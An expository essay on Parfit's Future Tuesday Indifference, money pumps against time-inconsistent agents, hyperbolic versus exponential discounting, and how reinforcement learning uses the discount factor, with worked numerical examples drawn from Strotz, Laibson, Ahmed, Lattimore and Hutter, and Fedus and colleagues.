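In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made a broader argument against subjectivism, the view that all our reasons for acting come from what we want. He claimed that everyone has a reason to want and try to avoid all future agony. If subjectivism is true, the hedonist seems to have no such reason on Monday, because he doesn't care about Tuesday's agony. Parfit concluded that subjectivism is false. Philosophers call this the Agony Argument.

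### A money pump on Monday and Tuesday

Throughout every Tuesday in the original case, the hedonist cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. He ignores a Tuesday's pain only while that Tuesday is in the future, so his preferences change at midnight even though he has learned nothing new.

A trader can take advantage of the change. Suppose the hedonist has an operation booked for Wednesday that will cause him 10 units of pain. A clumsier surgeon could operate on Tuesday evening, causing 50 units. The trader charges $10 for each change to the appointment, and the hedonist would otherwise spend each $10 on something worth 1 unit of pleasure at the weekend.

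On Monday, the trader offers to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday for a fee of 1 unit of pleasure. The hedonist counts Tuesday's 50 units of pain as nothing, so he thinks the fee spares him 10 units of pain, and he pays it. On Tuesday morning, the trader offers to move the operation back for a second fee. The hedonist now counts the 50 units in full, while Wednesday's operation and the fee total only 11, so he pays again.

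He ends up with the operation he started with and $20 less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent at the time but together are certain to leave him worse off. He is worse off by his standards on both Monday and Tuesday, because on either day he would rather have Wednesday's operation with the $20 than without it.

The example assumes that on a Tuesday the hedonist has normal concern for the rest of that day, and that he doesn't foresee the second offer. If he foresaw it, he would refuse the first offer, or pay extra on Monday to make the Tuesday appointment impossible to change.

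The man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away has a similar problem. Two months after he chooses the three weeks of pain, both options are less than a year away. He now discounts neither, so he would pay to switch to the two weeks.

### A version with fixed weights

The reversal disappears if the hedonist gives Tuesdays zero weight whenever he deliberates, including on Tuesdays themselves. He then values a plan by the formula

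V = Σ w(d) × u(d), where w(d) = 0 if day d is a Tuesday and 1 otherwise

and u(d) is how good or bad day d will feel. Today's date doesn't appear in the formula, so he ranks any two plans the same way every day. He can also leave out the days that have already passed, just as an agent that adds up its rewards can ignore those it has already received.

The two hedonists respond differently to the trader's second offer.

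| | Original hedonist | Hedonist with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: keep Wednesday's operation | Loses 10 | Loses 10 |
| Monday: pay to move it to Tuesday | Loses 1, so he pays | Loses 1, so he pays |
| Tuesday: keep Tuesday's operation | Loses 50 | Loses 0, so he keeps it |
| Tuesday: pay to move it back | Loses 11, so he pays | Loses 11 |
| Outcome | Wednesday's operation, $20 poorer | Tuesday's operation, $10 poorer |

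No other series of trades would work as a money pump against the second man. He accepts a trade for a fee only if it gives him a plan with a higher V than the one he had, so after any number of such trades, his plan has a higher V than the one he began with. It therefore can't be his original plan minus some money, which would have a lower V.

He can still come to harm. In the example, he suffers 50 units of pain instead of 10 and pays for the change. Someone could also pay him $1 a week to spend every Tuesday in agony, and he would accept as long as the agony didn't spoil his other days. Most people would call that exploitation, but by his own standards he gains from every trade and has no grounds for complaint.

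In Halevy's terms, the original hedonist is not stationary, time-invariant or dynamically consistent. The fixed hedonist is dynamically consistent but lacks the other two properties. He resembles Podgorski's Garfield, except that he gives no weight to pain on one day of the week, while Garfield gives it extra weight.

Parfit's objection that the name of a day is no reason to prefer agony applies to both versions, since it does not mention the change at midnight. But readers who agree with him about the original hedonist may be reacting to the man's regret on Tuesday over what he arranged on Monday. We therefore need the fixed version to test whether a consistent preference can be irrational.

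### Street's detached agent

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the preference in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She is a constructivist about reasons, meaning she holds that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, given the facts, and that those values don't have to meet any independent standard. An obvious objection is that somebody could have horrible or absurd values without making a mistake of fact or logic. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics, and the hedonist is one of her examples.

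In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell describes Street's distinction between a man whose preferences change at midnight and one whose preferences don't. On Monday the first man arranges to suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. Chappell notes that this raises the separate question of whether it is morally wrong for the Monday self to impose agony on the Tuesday self against his will.

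Street's second man, Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday's pain before, during or after it. She asks us to imagine that his mind goes through a regular cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, and that he becomes calmly detached from pain on Tuesdays. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy still feels pain on a Tuesday, but he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so his choice of a Tuesday operation no longer looks so clearly irrational.

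### Chappell's choice between Tuesday and Wednesday

Chappell replies that Indy's detachment changes the experience. If pain doesn't distress Indy on Tuesdays, a Tuesday operation may be less bad for him than a milder one on Wednesday. He may simply have the common preference to undergo pain when it will bother him least.

Chappell imagines Indy locked in a dungeon with no way of telling what day it is, to show that the date itself isn't what matters to him. One day Indy notices that he has stopped minding pain, and works out that it must be Tuesday. Parfit's hedonist couldn't do this, because he has to believe that a day is a Tuesday before he can disregard its pain.

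Chappell therefore proposes a third character, whose mind works the same way all week and who disregards Tuesdays simply because they are Tuesdays. If he thought on a Tuesday that it was another day, pain would be as agonising for him as usual.

Chappell then offers a choice involving an experience machine, an imaginary device that can give someone any experience in full.

- On Tuesday, the machine will make him suffer intensely. If necessary, it will convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
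- On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

A man who gives no weight to suffering on Tuesdays has to choose to suffer on Tuesday. It is less clear what Indy would choose, and Chappell thinks either answer is a problem for Street. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and the question had never come up because he could always detach himself. If he chooses Tuesday, his detachment can't explain his choice, and he looks as irrational as Parfit's hedonist.

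The third character would pay to turn off the machine while it was running, but only because he had the date wrong. His weight for Tuesdays would still be zero, so the payment doesn't make him inconsistent. A trader who knew the date could profit from his mistake, as traders can from anyone's false beliefs.

Chappell seems right that Indy's calm doesn't make the fixed preference more reasonable. An ordinary hedonist with Indy's constitution could make the same choices without giving Tuesdays any special weight. But Chappell relies on intuition when he says choosing the intense suffering would be irrational. A constructivist could reply that Indy would choose Tuesday, and that this would be very strange but not a mistake. To answer this objection, Chappell needs a reason why ends shouldn't draw arbitrary distinctions.

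### Are simpler ends more rational?

Scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well, and they would be suspicious of a law of physics that made an exception for Tuesdays. Perhaps we should be equally suspicious of a goal that makes one. In *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), Chappell argues along these lines that the hedonist's indifference to future Tuesdays is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike. A more coherent set of desires would include the same concern for Tuesdays as for any other day.

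The philosopher Michael Smith had proposed a similar standard in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. As Smith explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he thought that a desire for something for its own sake is open to criticism if it isn't suitably general, or if it doesn't belong to a coherent and unified set of desires.

A commenter on Chappell's 2007 post objected that this standard would rule out far too much. If it is more coherent to want happiness every day than every day but Tuesday, it should be more coherent still to want it for everyone, not just oneself. The next steps would be to include every organism, then every emotion, and eventually every feature of every object. The simplest preference would rank all outcomes equally, and someone who had it would never prefer one action to another.

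Chappell takes some of these steps. He argues that even an amoralist who cares about himself and his friends would have a more unified set of desires if he also cared about people in general. But the same reasoning seems to count against caring more about one's own community than about strangers, which Parfit thought was perfectly rational.

Chappell also has to explain why we shouldn't be completely indifferent. He answers that only some distinctions have real significance. Happiness differs from misery in a way that gives us a reason to prefer it, while Tuesday doesn't differ from Wednesday in any such way. This is plausible, but it isn't an appeal to simplicity, because we have to know which distinctions matter before we can say which ends are too complicated.

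The hedonist could also simplify his ends, and remove the exception for Tuesdays, by ceasing to care about pain on any day. Few people would call that an improvement, and in *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell says it would only compound the error. A rule against arbitrary distinctions limits which desires people can combine, but doesn't require any particular desire.

The comparison with science is doubtful too. We prefer simpler theories mainly because we think they are more likely to be true. Simplicity might also be some evidence about which things are worth wanting, but only if there is a truth about that.

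Smith accepts that people can have general, coherent and unified desires that are still idiosyncratic. In 1994 he tried to solve this problem by adding a test, which a desire passes if everyone whose desires and beliefs were otherwise beyond criticism would come to share it. The fixed hedonist is a problem for this test. If his desires are otherwise beyond criticism, then not everyone would come to care about Tuesday's pain, and by this test even ordinary people's concern about it would be arbitrary. If his desires are open to criticism, we still need to know why. Smith now thinks his earlier answer was wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

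### The appeal to what pain is like

Parfit and Chappell are realists about reasons. They think some things matter in a way that gives everyone a reason to care about them, whatever each person wants. Realists can make a more direct argument.

1. Pain is worth avoiding because of how it feels.
2. A pain on Tuesday feels the same as an otherwise identical pain on Wednesday.
3. So the pain on Tuesday is equally worth avoiding.

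This argument doesn't depend on whether ends are simple, and it applies equally to someone who is indifferent to pain on every day. It resembles the general argument that timing is arbitrary, but it adds a claim about why pain matters.

The hedonist might answer that his indifference is a matter of taste, like a preference for chocolate over vanilla. In the discussion of his 2007 post, Chappell replies, much as Podgorski does about ice cream, that a taste concerns what an experience is like for someone. A taste can't be irrational, but it can give that person a good reason for a preference. So if Tuesday's pain is less unpleasant for the hedonist, he has a good reason to choose it, but he is in the same position as Indy. If it is just as unpleasant, he can't defend his choice as a taste.

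David Sobel thinks subjectivists can explain why the hedonist should avoid the Tuesday operation. As Chappell describes his proposal, subjectivists could accept that if you will have a reason to get something later, you have a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday, the original hedonist will badly want the pain to stop. That will give him a reason to stop it, so he already has a reason on Monday to prevent it.

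This seems to work for the original hedonist, but the fixed hedonist won't care about the pain on Tuesday either, so there may be no later reason for Sobel's principle to pass back to Monday. Sobel could reply that nobody can be in agony without wanting it to stop. If so, on Tuesday the fixed hedonist will want his agony to stop, even though he gives the day zero weight, and Sobel's principle will apply to him too. If he doesn't have this desire, he isn't in agony, and his case is like Indy's.

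Chappell also objects that Sobel's proposal makes earlier reasons depend on later desires, whereas many subjectivists think a person's reasons must come from what she cares about when she deliberates. Chappell's other objection is that the proposal gives people a reason to act to avoid agony, but no reason to want to avoid it. For a subjectivist, the later desire counts because the person will have it, whatever it is for, so an equally strong desire to be in agony, without enjoying it, would count just as much.

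### Humean and constructivist replies

In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith explains why Hume thought there could be no reasons for a basic desire. If someone wants an umbrella to stay dry, her desire includes the belief that the umbrella will keep her dry, and evidence can count for or against that belief. A basic desire includes no belief, so evidence has no bearing on it. The fixed hedonist books the Tuesday operation because he wants to avoid pain on other days and believes this will help. His belief is true, and a Humean can find nothing else to criticise.

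Chappell finds this position close to nihilism. He asks why we would have any reason to pursue an end if we have no reason to want it. His question assumes that reasons come before values, and constructivists deny this. They can answer that valuing an end gives someone reasons to pursue it, even if she had no prior reason to value it.

In *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, Parfit argued that people who reject reasons for caring should also reject reasons for believing, and might then as well give up philosophy and science. But a reason for a belief is, as Smith points out, roughly evidence that the belief is true, and this explanation doesn't assume that there are reasons for basic desires. Desires aren't true or false, so a Humean can accept reasons for belief while denying that there are reasons for basic desires.

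Smith himself is drawn to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that desires can be correct even though they can't be true. On this view, a desire is correct if the thing desired is desirable, and a reason for the desire is evidence that the thing is desirable. Parfit could then be right that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony, even if he was wrong to think that nobody can explain reasons in other terms. But a constructivist will ask what makes it desirable for the fixed hedonist to be free of pain on a Tuesday if he never cares about it.

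Chappell points out that her subjectivism gives a desire to suffer agony or to count blades of grass the same standing as an equally strong desire to avoid agony. Many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and they have good grounds for calling the fixed hedonist substantively irrational.

Reasons to care about future Tuesdays may never convince the fixed hedonist. The commenter on the 2007 post remarked that a creature with a different evolutionary history might find it obvious that misery is better than happiness, or that Tuesdays don't matter. Chappell replied that a reason can be good even if some possible minds would fail to recognise it. The hedonist could understand this reply perfectly well and still keep his appointment on Tuesday. This is why Bostrom says that such an agent need not be unintelligent, though he takes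 no side on whether it is irrational.

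## Why can hyperbolic discounters be exploited?

The trader could profit from Parfit's original hedonist because the hedonist's preferences change at midnight on Monday. A hyperbolic discounter treats no day of the week as special, but its preferences can also change without its learning anything new, because the rewards it is choosing between have come closer.

### A choice between 60 and 100

Suppose an agent values a reward of size A, due in D days, at A/(1 + D). This is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per day, which is very steep but keeps the arithmetic simple. The agent can choose 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 12, and it always measures delay from the current day.

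| Current day | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/11 ≈ 5.5 | 100/13 ≈ 7.7 | 100 |
| 7 | 60/4 = 15 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 | 100 |
| 8 | 60/3 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 | Neither |
| 9 | 60/2 = 30 | 100/4 = 25 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 100/3 ≈ 33.3 | 60 |

The agent prefers the 100 as long as it gives day 12 more than 60 per cent of the weight it gives day 10. On day 0 the figure is 85 per cent, because waiting twelve days is not much worse than waiting ten. It drops to 60 per cent on day 8 and 33 per cent on day 10, when the agent is choosing between waiting two days and not waiting at all.

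Suppose the agent starts with a claim to the 60. On day 0, a trader offers to swap it for a claim to the 100, for a fee of 1. The swap is worth about 2.2 to the agent, so the agent pays. On day 10, the trader offers to swap the claims back for another fee of 1. The agent now values the 60 at 26.7 more than the 100, so it pays again. It ends up with the 60 it started with and is 2 poorer. The trader could have charged almost 29 in total for the two swaps.

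This pump works only once for each pair of rewards, because the agent's preference changes only once. Someone with circular preferences between apples, oranges and bananas could keep paying to swap the same three pieces of fruit. The trader needs new rewards to keep taking money from the hyperbolic discounter.

### The same curve counted from day 0

Suppose a second agent uses the same curve but always counts the days from day 0, so its weights for day 10 and day 12 stay at 1/11 and 1/13. On day 10 it still compares 60/11 with 100/13 and prefers the 100. It pays the trader's first fee, refuses the second offer, and ends up with 100 less the fee of 1.

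Only the ratios between weights affect the agent's choices, so we can multiply all the weights by 11, which gives a reward that the agent can have at once a weight of 1 instead of 1/11. On day 10, the 60 is then worth 60 and the 100 is worth 84.6. The agent has become more patient, because waiting two days from day 10 reduces a reward's value by 15 per cent, whereas waiting two days from day 0 would have reduced it by 67 per cent.

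*Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) uses this formula as an example of hyperbolic discounting that nobody can exploit. The two agents have identical discount curves on day 0, but only the one that restarts its curve can be exploited, as Rasmusen's example of calendar-year weights suggests.

Choices made on a single day therefore can't show whether an agent is exploitable, and neither can a curve fitted to a language model's answers on one occasion. Wheeler's *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) shows that hyperbolic weights satisfy a set of coherence axioms at any one time, including a ban on accepting sure losses. In one example, an investment manager prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in a year, but $1,200 in six years to $1,000 in five. Wheeler calls this a preference reversal, but the manager makes both choices on the same day, and we don't know what he will want in five years.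 Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" both for a difference between two choices made at the same time and for a change in a single choice over time.

Restarting the curve is harmless if the curve is exponential. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that no other delay-based curve has this property. His reasoning is easy to follow with whole years. In 1956, the years 1957 and 1958 are one and two years away. In 1957, they are zero and one year away. If the agent is to weigh the two years against each other in the same way on both occasions, then

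w(2)/w(1) = w(1)/w(0).

The same argument applies to every later pair of years, so each extra year has to multiply the weight by the same factor.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

The agent that pays the trader twice is naive, because on day 0 it assumes it will still want the 100 on day 10. Strotz called people like this spendthrifts. He thought that someone who foresees the change can either bind herself to the plan she now prefers or choose a different plan that allows for her future disobedience. Economists call an agent that takes the second option sophisticated.

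A sophisticated agent with a claim to the 60 turns down the trader's first offer. It knows that if it buys the 100 it will later pay to swap back, so it is choosing between the 60 and the 60 less 2. It avoids this pump, but it never gets the 100, which on day 0 it values more than the 60. If it could bind itself on day 0, it would pay the trader's fee and up to 1.2 more to make the swap permanent.

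| Agent | Day 0 | Day 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys the 100 | Pays to swap back | 60, less 2 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses | Takes the 60 | 60 |
| Committed | Buys the 100 and binds itself | Can't swap | 100, less 1 and the cost of binding |
| Plan-keeping | Buys the 100 | Refuses to swap | 100, less 1 |

People often pay to bind themselves. Strotz mentioned Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return, and said he took his own academic salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, forgoing interest he could have used. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* quotes these examples and adds assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and pensions. In his model, consumers must start selling such an asset one period before they can spend the money. In the 60-or-100 example, requiring the agent to request any swap three days in advance would be enough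 to bind it, because it would have to ask for the 60 by day 7, when it still prefers the 100.

According to Laibson, over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held in 1994 were illiquid. People also buy houses to live in, but if these assets are valuable partly because they restrain spending, then financial products that make it easier to borrow against them could leave people worse off.

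An agent could also arrange a penalty for changing its mind. The penalty would have to be more than 26.7 to keep it from swapping on day 10. Laibson doubts that such contracts would work, partly because American courts generally won't enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's loss. The agent could also renegotiate. On day 10, it could offer the other party 10 to cancel the contract, and that party would do better to accept, because they would get nothing if the agent kept to the contract. A program that could rewrite its own discount function might be able to bind itself more reliably.

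Some animals learn to commit themselves to a choice in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin describe, in simplified form, pigeon experiments by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green and by the psychiatrist George Ainslie. According to *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, Ainslie also uses hyperbolic curves to explain why people abandon long-term plans on impulse. A pigeon could peck one key for a small amount of food soon or another for a larger amount later, and it could change its choice before the food arrived. Pecking a third key removed the chance to change. Few pigeons used the third key much in the early rounds. Most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched from the larger reward to the smaller one. So an agent may be able to learn commitment from experience, without working out its own discount function.

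The plan-keeping agent needs no such device. On day 10 it would rather have the 60, but it sticks to its plan anyway. Strotz thought this was irrational, because the fact that a plan used to be best is no reason to follow it once it no longer is. Plan-keeping does give the best result in the table by the standards of day 0. But by the standards of day 10 the agent is giving up 60 for something worth 33, so a defender of plan-keeping needs some reason why the earlier standards should prevail. The plan-keeper also makes the same choices as the agent that counts from day 0, so an observer who saw only its choices could not tell whether it was overruling its current preferences or its preferences had never changed.

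### A pump that foresight does not stop

Ahmed says exploitation can succeed even if the agent foresees every offer. In his example, an agent that starts with 60 units of well-being on each of two days ends up with 50 on each. The same design works against the agent with the discount curve 1/(1 + D).

Suppose this agent is due to receive 60 on day 10 and another 60 on day 12. On day 0, the trader offers it 30 more on day 12 in return for 20 of its day-10 reward. On day 10, he offers it 15 more at once in return for 40 of its day-12 reward.

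| Trades accepted | Received on day 10 | Received on day 12 | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 10.1 | 80 |
| First only | 40 | 90 | 10.6 | 70 |
| Second only | 75 | 20 | 8.4 | 81.7 |
| Both | 55 | 50 | 8.8 | 71.7 |

On day 10 the agent will accept the second trade whether or not it accepted the first, since 81.7 is more than 80 and 71.7 is more than 70. A sophisticated agent knows this on day 0, so it knows it can't get the outcome in either of the first two rows. It accepts the first trade because, on day 0, it prefers making both trades to making only the second. It then receives less on both days than if it had never traded.

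This works only if the trader will make the second offer regardless of what happens on day 0. If he makes it only to agents that accepted the first, a sophisticated agent will refuse the first and keep its 60 and 60. So Ahmed is right that foresight isn't a complete defence, but whether it helps depends on the trader's strategy.

The trader could also charge a sophisticated agent for not making it an offer. Suppose the agent already has a claim to the 100 and expects the trader to offer it the 60 on day 10. On day 0 it would pay up to about 2.2 for a binding promise not to make that offer. An agent with fixed weights would pay nothing, because it would turn down the offer anyway.

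### What does a money pump prove?

The pump shows that the agent's preferences on different days can together lead it to a result that, on every one of those days, it considers worse than another it could have had. Ahmed says, fairly cautiously, that being exploitable is a reason to call such preferences irrational, and that they are in any case inefficient.

As with Dougherty's pain pump, a combination of preferences makes the agent exploitable. Its preferences on day 0 and day 10 are each harmless alone. An exponential discounter would choose the 100 on both days if its γ were above about 0.775 a day, and the 60 on both days if its γ were lower, and in neither case could it be pumped. The pump therefore doesn't show which of the two preferences is at fault.

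The money pump also does not show that agents should be temporally neutral. It supports dynamic consistency, and an agent can be dynamically consistent and still extremely impatient. For example, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 per day would take 60 now over 239 in two days. Most of us would think this foolish, but a trader could not make money from the agent by offering to swap the two rewards back and forth.

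Some people will doubt that it proves even this much. A trader could make money from a couple with a joint bank account if one partner was patient, the other wasn't, and they took turns making decisions, but we wouldn't conclude that either partner was irrational. Anyone who thinks an agent's attitudes at different times are as separate as two people's can say the same about the hyperbolic discounter. The practical problem remains, though, for an agent that has to carry out long plans.

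### Weights that change with the agent's age

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study this problem in a more general setting. Their agent may have a completely different set of weights at each age. If dᵏₜ is the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t, it values its future at

Vₖ = Σ dᵏₜ × rₜ, summed over all steps t from k onwards.

They prove that such an agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment exactly when, for each step k, there is a single number αₖ such that

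dᵏₜ = αₖ × d¹ₜ for every t from k onwards.

This means that the agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it ages but may not change their ratios. Rescaling can't make the agent change its mind, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. But if the ratio between two dates' weights changes, we can design a choice between a reward on one date and a reward on the other in which the agent does change its mind, as the agent did with the 60 and the 100.

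In that example, with day 0 as the first step, the agent that restarts its curve increases the weight of day 10 elevenfold by the time day 10 arrives, from 1/11 to 1. Over the same period, the weight of day 12 increases only 4.3 times, from 1/13 to 1/3. No single multiplier gives both increases, so this agent fails the test. The agent that counts from day 0 passes with a multiplier of 1. The hedonist who always gives Tuesdays zero weight also passes, because the test doesn't restrict the weights an agent starts with.

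Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly an inconsistent agent can do even without a trader. At every step, their agent can either stop and collect a reward or carry on. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At the first step, it plans to wait and collect 2/3. At the second step, it could get 3/4 by waiting once more, so it waits again. The same happens at every later step, so it never collects a reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would stop at the third step and collect 3/4.

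Many game-playing programs also look ahead a fixed number of moves. Lattimore and Hutter say that this seldom seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games reward players in this way. They also prove that small changes in an agent's weights can cause only small losses by the standards it had at the first step. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights, for example, won't do much harm.

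One proposal for an agent that knows its weights will change is to treat each step as a different player in a game. Each player controls one action and judges the results by its own weights. The agent looks for a policy that no player would gain by deviating from, given what the others will do. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In a finite game, the agent can find one by starting at the last step and working backwards.

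In one of their examples, an agent at step 1 gives rewards in the first three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 immediately, which it values at 8. Or it can take 1 now and choose at step 2 between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 at step 3. At step 1, it values these two paths at 5 and 9. It prefers the path worth 9, but at step 2 its weights for the second and third steps will be 3 and 1. It will then value the immediate 3 at 9 and the alternative at 6, so it will take the 3. The agent foresees this at step 1 and takes the 4, because it values that at 8 and the path it would actually follow at 5.

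Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such policy exists under their assumptions, which include a limit on how much distant rewards can matter. But there may be several, with different values. The agent that never stopped has two. In one it is prepared to stop at every odd-numbered step, and in the other at every even-numbered step. Both are stable, because each player prefers to wait if the next one will stop, and to stop if the next one won't. The first policy yields 1/2 and the second yields 2/3, and the theory provides no rule for choosing between them. The first player could choose the second policy, but Lattimore and Hutter see the problem as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

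They also show that in some cases no single set of weights would lead an ordinary maximiser to follow the equilibrium policy, so we can't always describe a sophisticated agent as a consistent one with different tastes.

### Could hyperbolic discounting be a response to risk?

The main defence of hyperbolic curves is that they may reflect the risk that a reward will disappear while the agent waits, rather than a pure time preference. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen may lose them all to a flock of crows. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a reward will disappear, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ per day, the chance that a reward lasts D days is e^(−λD). An agent that gives equal weight to all times but allows for this risk will discount exponentially, with γ = e^(−λ).

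Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that doesn't know how high the rate is. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the mathematics. Suppose the agent thinks low rates are more likely than high ones, with a probability density of e^(−λ), so that the average rate is 1 a day. To find the overall chance that a reward will last D days, we average over the possible rates:

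∫ e^(−λ) × e^(−λD) dλ = 1/(1 + D), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

This is the curve in the 60-or-100 example. It flattens because most rewards that face a high hazard disappear early. A reward that has lasted ten days is probably fairly safe, so two more days add little risk. Ahmed's argument about fading memories and character traits uses the same mathematics.

However, an agent that discounts for this reason should change its estimate of the hazard as time passes. Suppose that it is day 10 and neither reward has disappeared. A rate of λ gave them a chance of e^(−10λ) of lasting this long. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its original density by this chance, which gives a density proportional to e^(−11λ) and an average rate of 1/11 a day. Its discount curve from day 10 is therefore

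1/(1 + D/11).

At a delay of two days the weight is 11/13, so the 100 is now worth 84.6, compared with 60 for the earlier reward, and the agent sticks to its plan. We got the same values by counting the original curve from day 0, and they match exactly on every other day too. After t days without a loss, the updated weight for a delay of D days is (1 + t)/(1 + t + D).

Ahmed makes this objection to Sozou, who had claimed that his model produced preference reversals. Dasgupta and Maskin also object, and say that the agent should become even more determined to keep to its plan. That seems slightly too strong, because the 100 is worth 1.41 times as much as the 60 on both day 0 and day 10.

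If a new hazard rate were drawn independently each day from the same distribution, the justified curve would be exponential. The agent could learn nothing about tomorrow's rate from past survival, so a reward would have an even chance of lasting each day and a 0.5^D chance of lasting D days. Uncertainty about the hazard can therefore justify a hyperbolic curve on day 0, but not restarting that curve every morning.

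Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different explanation, in which the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. Suppose the hazard rate is known to be 0.3 a day, and each reward has a 5 per cent chance of arriving on each day before it is due. Then the reward of 60 has a 50 per cent chance of arriving early, and the reward of 100 has a 60 per cent chance. On day 0, their formula gives the 100 an expected value of 17.3 and the 60 an expected value of 11.0. Just before day 10, if neither has arrived, the 100 is worth 58.9 and the 60 is worth 60. The agent switches to the 60 because most of the 100's initial value came from the chance that it would arrive early, and much of that chance has gone.

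This agent reverses its preference because it has learned something, so it isn't dynamically inconsistent. It wouldn't want to bind itself on day 0. A trader who charged it for a swap in each direction would not be running a money pump, since the agent had a chance of getting 100 early between the swaps.

Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges suited to this kind of uncertainty. These urges mislead a pigeon in a laboratory where food never comes early, until it learns to peck the third key. This explanation fits the experiments, but testing it properly would require evidence about the choices pigeons face in the wild.

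Fedus and colleagues built learning agents that discount hyperbolically. Standard methods estimate the value of a situation from the value of the next one, which is straightforward only if each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor. The team therefore trained an agent to make many value estimates at once, each with its own discount factor γ, and used a weighted average of them to approximate the hyperbolically discounted value.

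They tested the agent in a simple environment called Pathworld, where it chooses one of several paths. Longer paths have larger rewards, but the agent may die on the way, and the hidden hazard rate is redrawn for each attempt. When the agent's beliefs about the hazard were accurate, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002. The best of the single discount factors they tried gave an error of 0.566, although an agent using a well-chosen one still picked the right path.

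The agent makes only one decision in Pathworld, so it can never reverse it. On Atari video games, where an agent makes thousands of decisions, the hyperbolic agent outperformed a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned the same set of estimates and acted on an ordinary exponential one did about as well. The improvement seems to have come from learning about many time horizons, not from acting on a hyperbolic curve.

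Within a game, the hyperbolic agent measures delay from each new situation and keeps the same k, which leaves it open to the same preference reversal as the agent choosing between 60 and 100. If it discounted hyperbolically because it faced a constant hazard of unknown size, k should fall to k/(1 + kt) after it survives t steps.

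## What does the discount factor do in reinforcement learning?

An exponential discounter keeps to its plans whatever its γ, so requiring consistency doesn't help an engineer choose γ. In reinforcement learning, engineers mostly choose it for reasons that have little to do with how much later rewards ought to matter.

### The Bellman equation

The return at one step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after:

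Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

An agent can therefore work out how good a situation is from how good the next ones are, without following every possible future to its end. If V(s) is the highest expected return available from situation s, then

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a leads to situation s′. This is the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s.

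Rawat illustrates it with a manager who decides each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine. A low-mileage engine earns 1 per period and has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage engine, which earns only 0.2. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and provides a low-mileage one for the next period. If γ is 0.9 and the manager replaces the engine only when its mileage is high, then

- V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × [½V(low) + ½V(high)]
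- V(high) = −0.5 + 0.9 × V(low)

which gives V(low) ≈ 5.34 and V(high) ≈ 4.31. Keeping a high-mileage engine for one more period would be worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 ≈ 4.08, so the manager is right to replace it. With a γ below about 0.61, the best policy would be never to replace the engine, because the cost comes at once and the extra earnings come later.

### Why engineers discount

If no reward is larger than R, a discounted return can't exceed R/(1 − γ). Without discounting, if the steps go on forever, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so the agent couldn't rank them by their totals.

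Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easier to solve. We can start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the guesses converge on a single solution. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in the error takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 there is no such guarantee. In an endless task, the equation would still hold if we added the same number to every value, so it wouldn't have a unique solution.

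A third benefit of discounting is less noisy learning. The return from a long run depends on many later events, most of which have little to do with the action the agent is evaluating. A lower γ reduces their influence but introduces some bias. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, cite a result by Petrik and Scherrer that when rewards are rare, a lower γ may improve an agent's performance even if the designer cares equally about all rewards. The agent's value estimates become more accurate, which can outweigh the harm from optimizing a slightly wrong objective.

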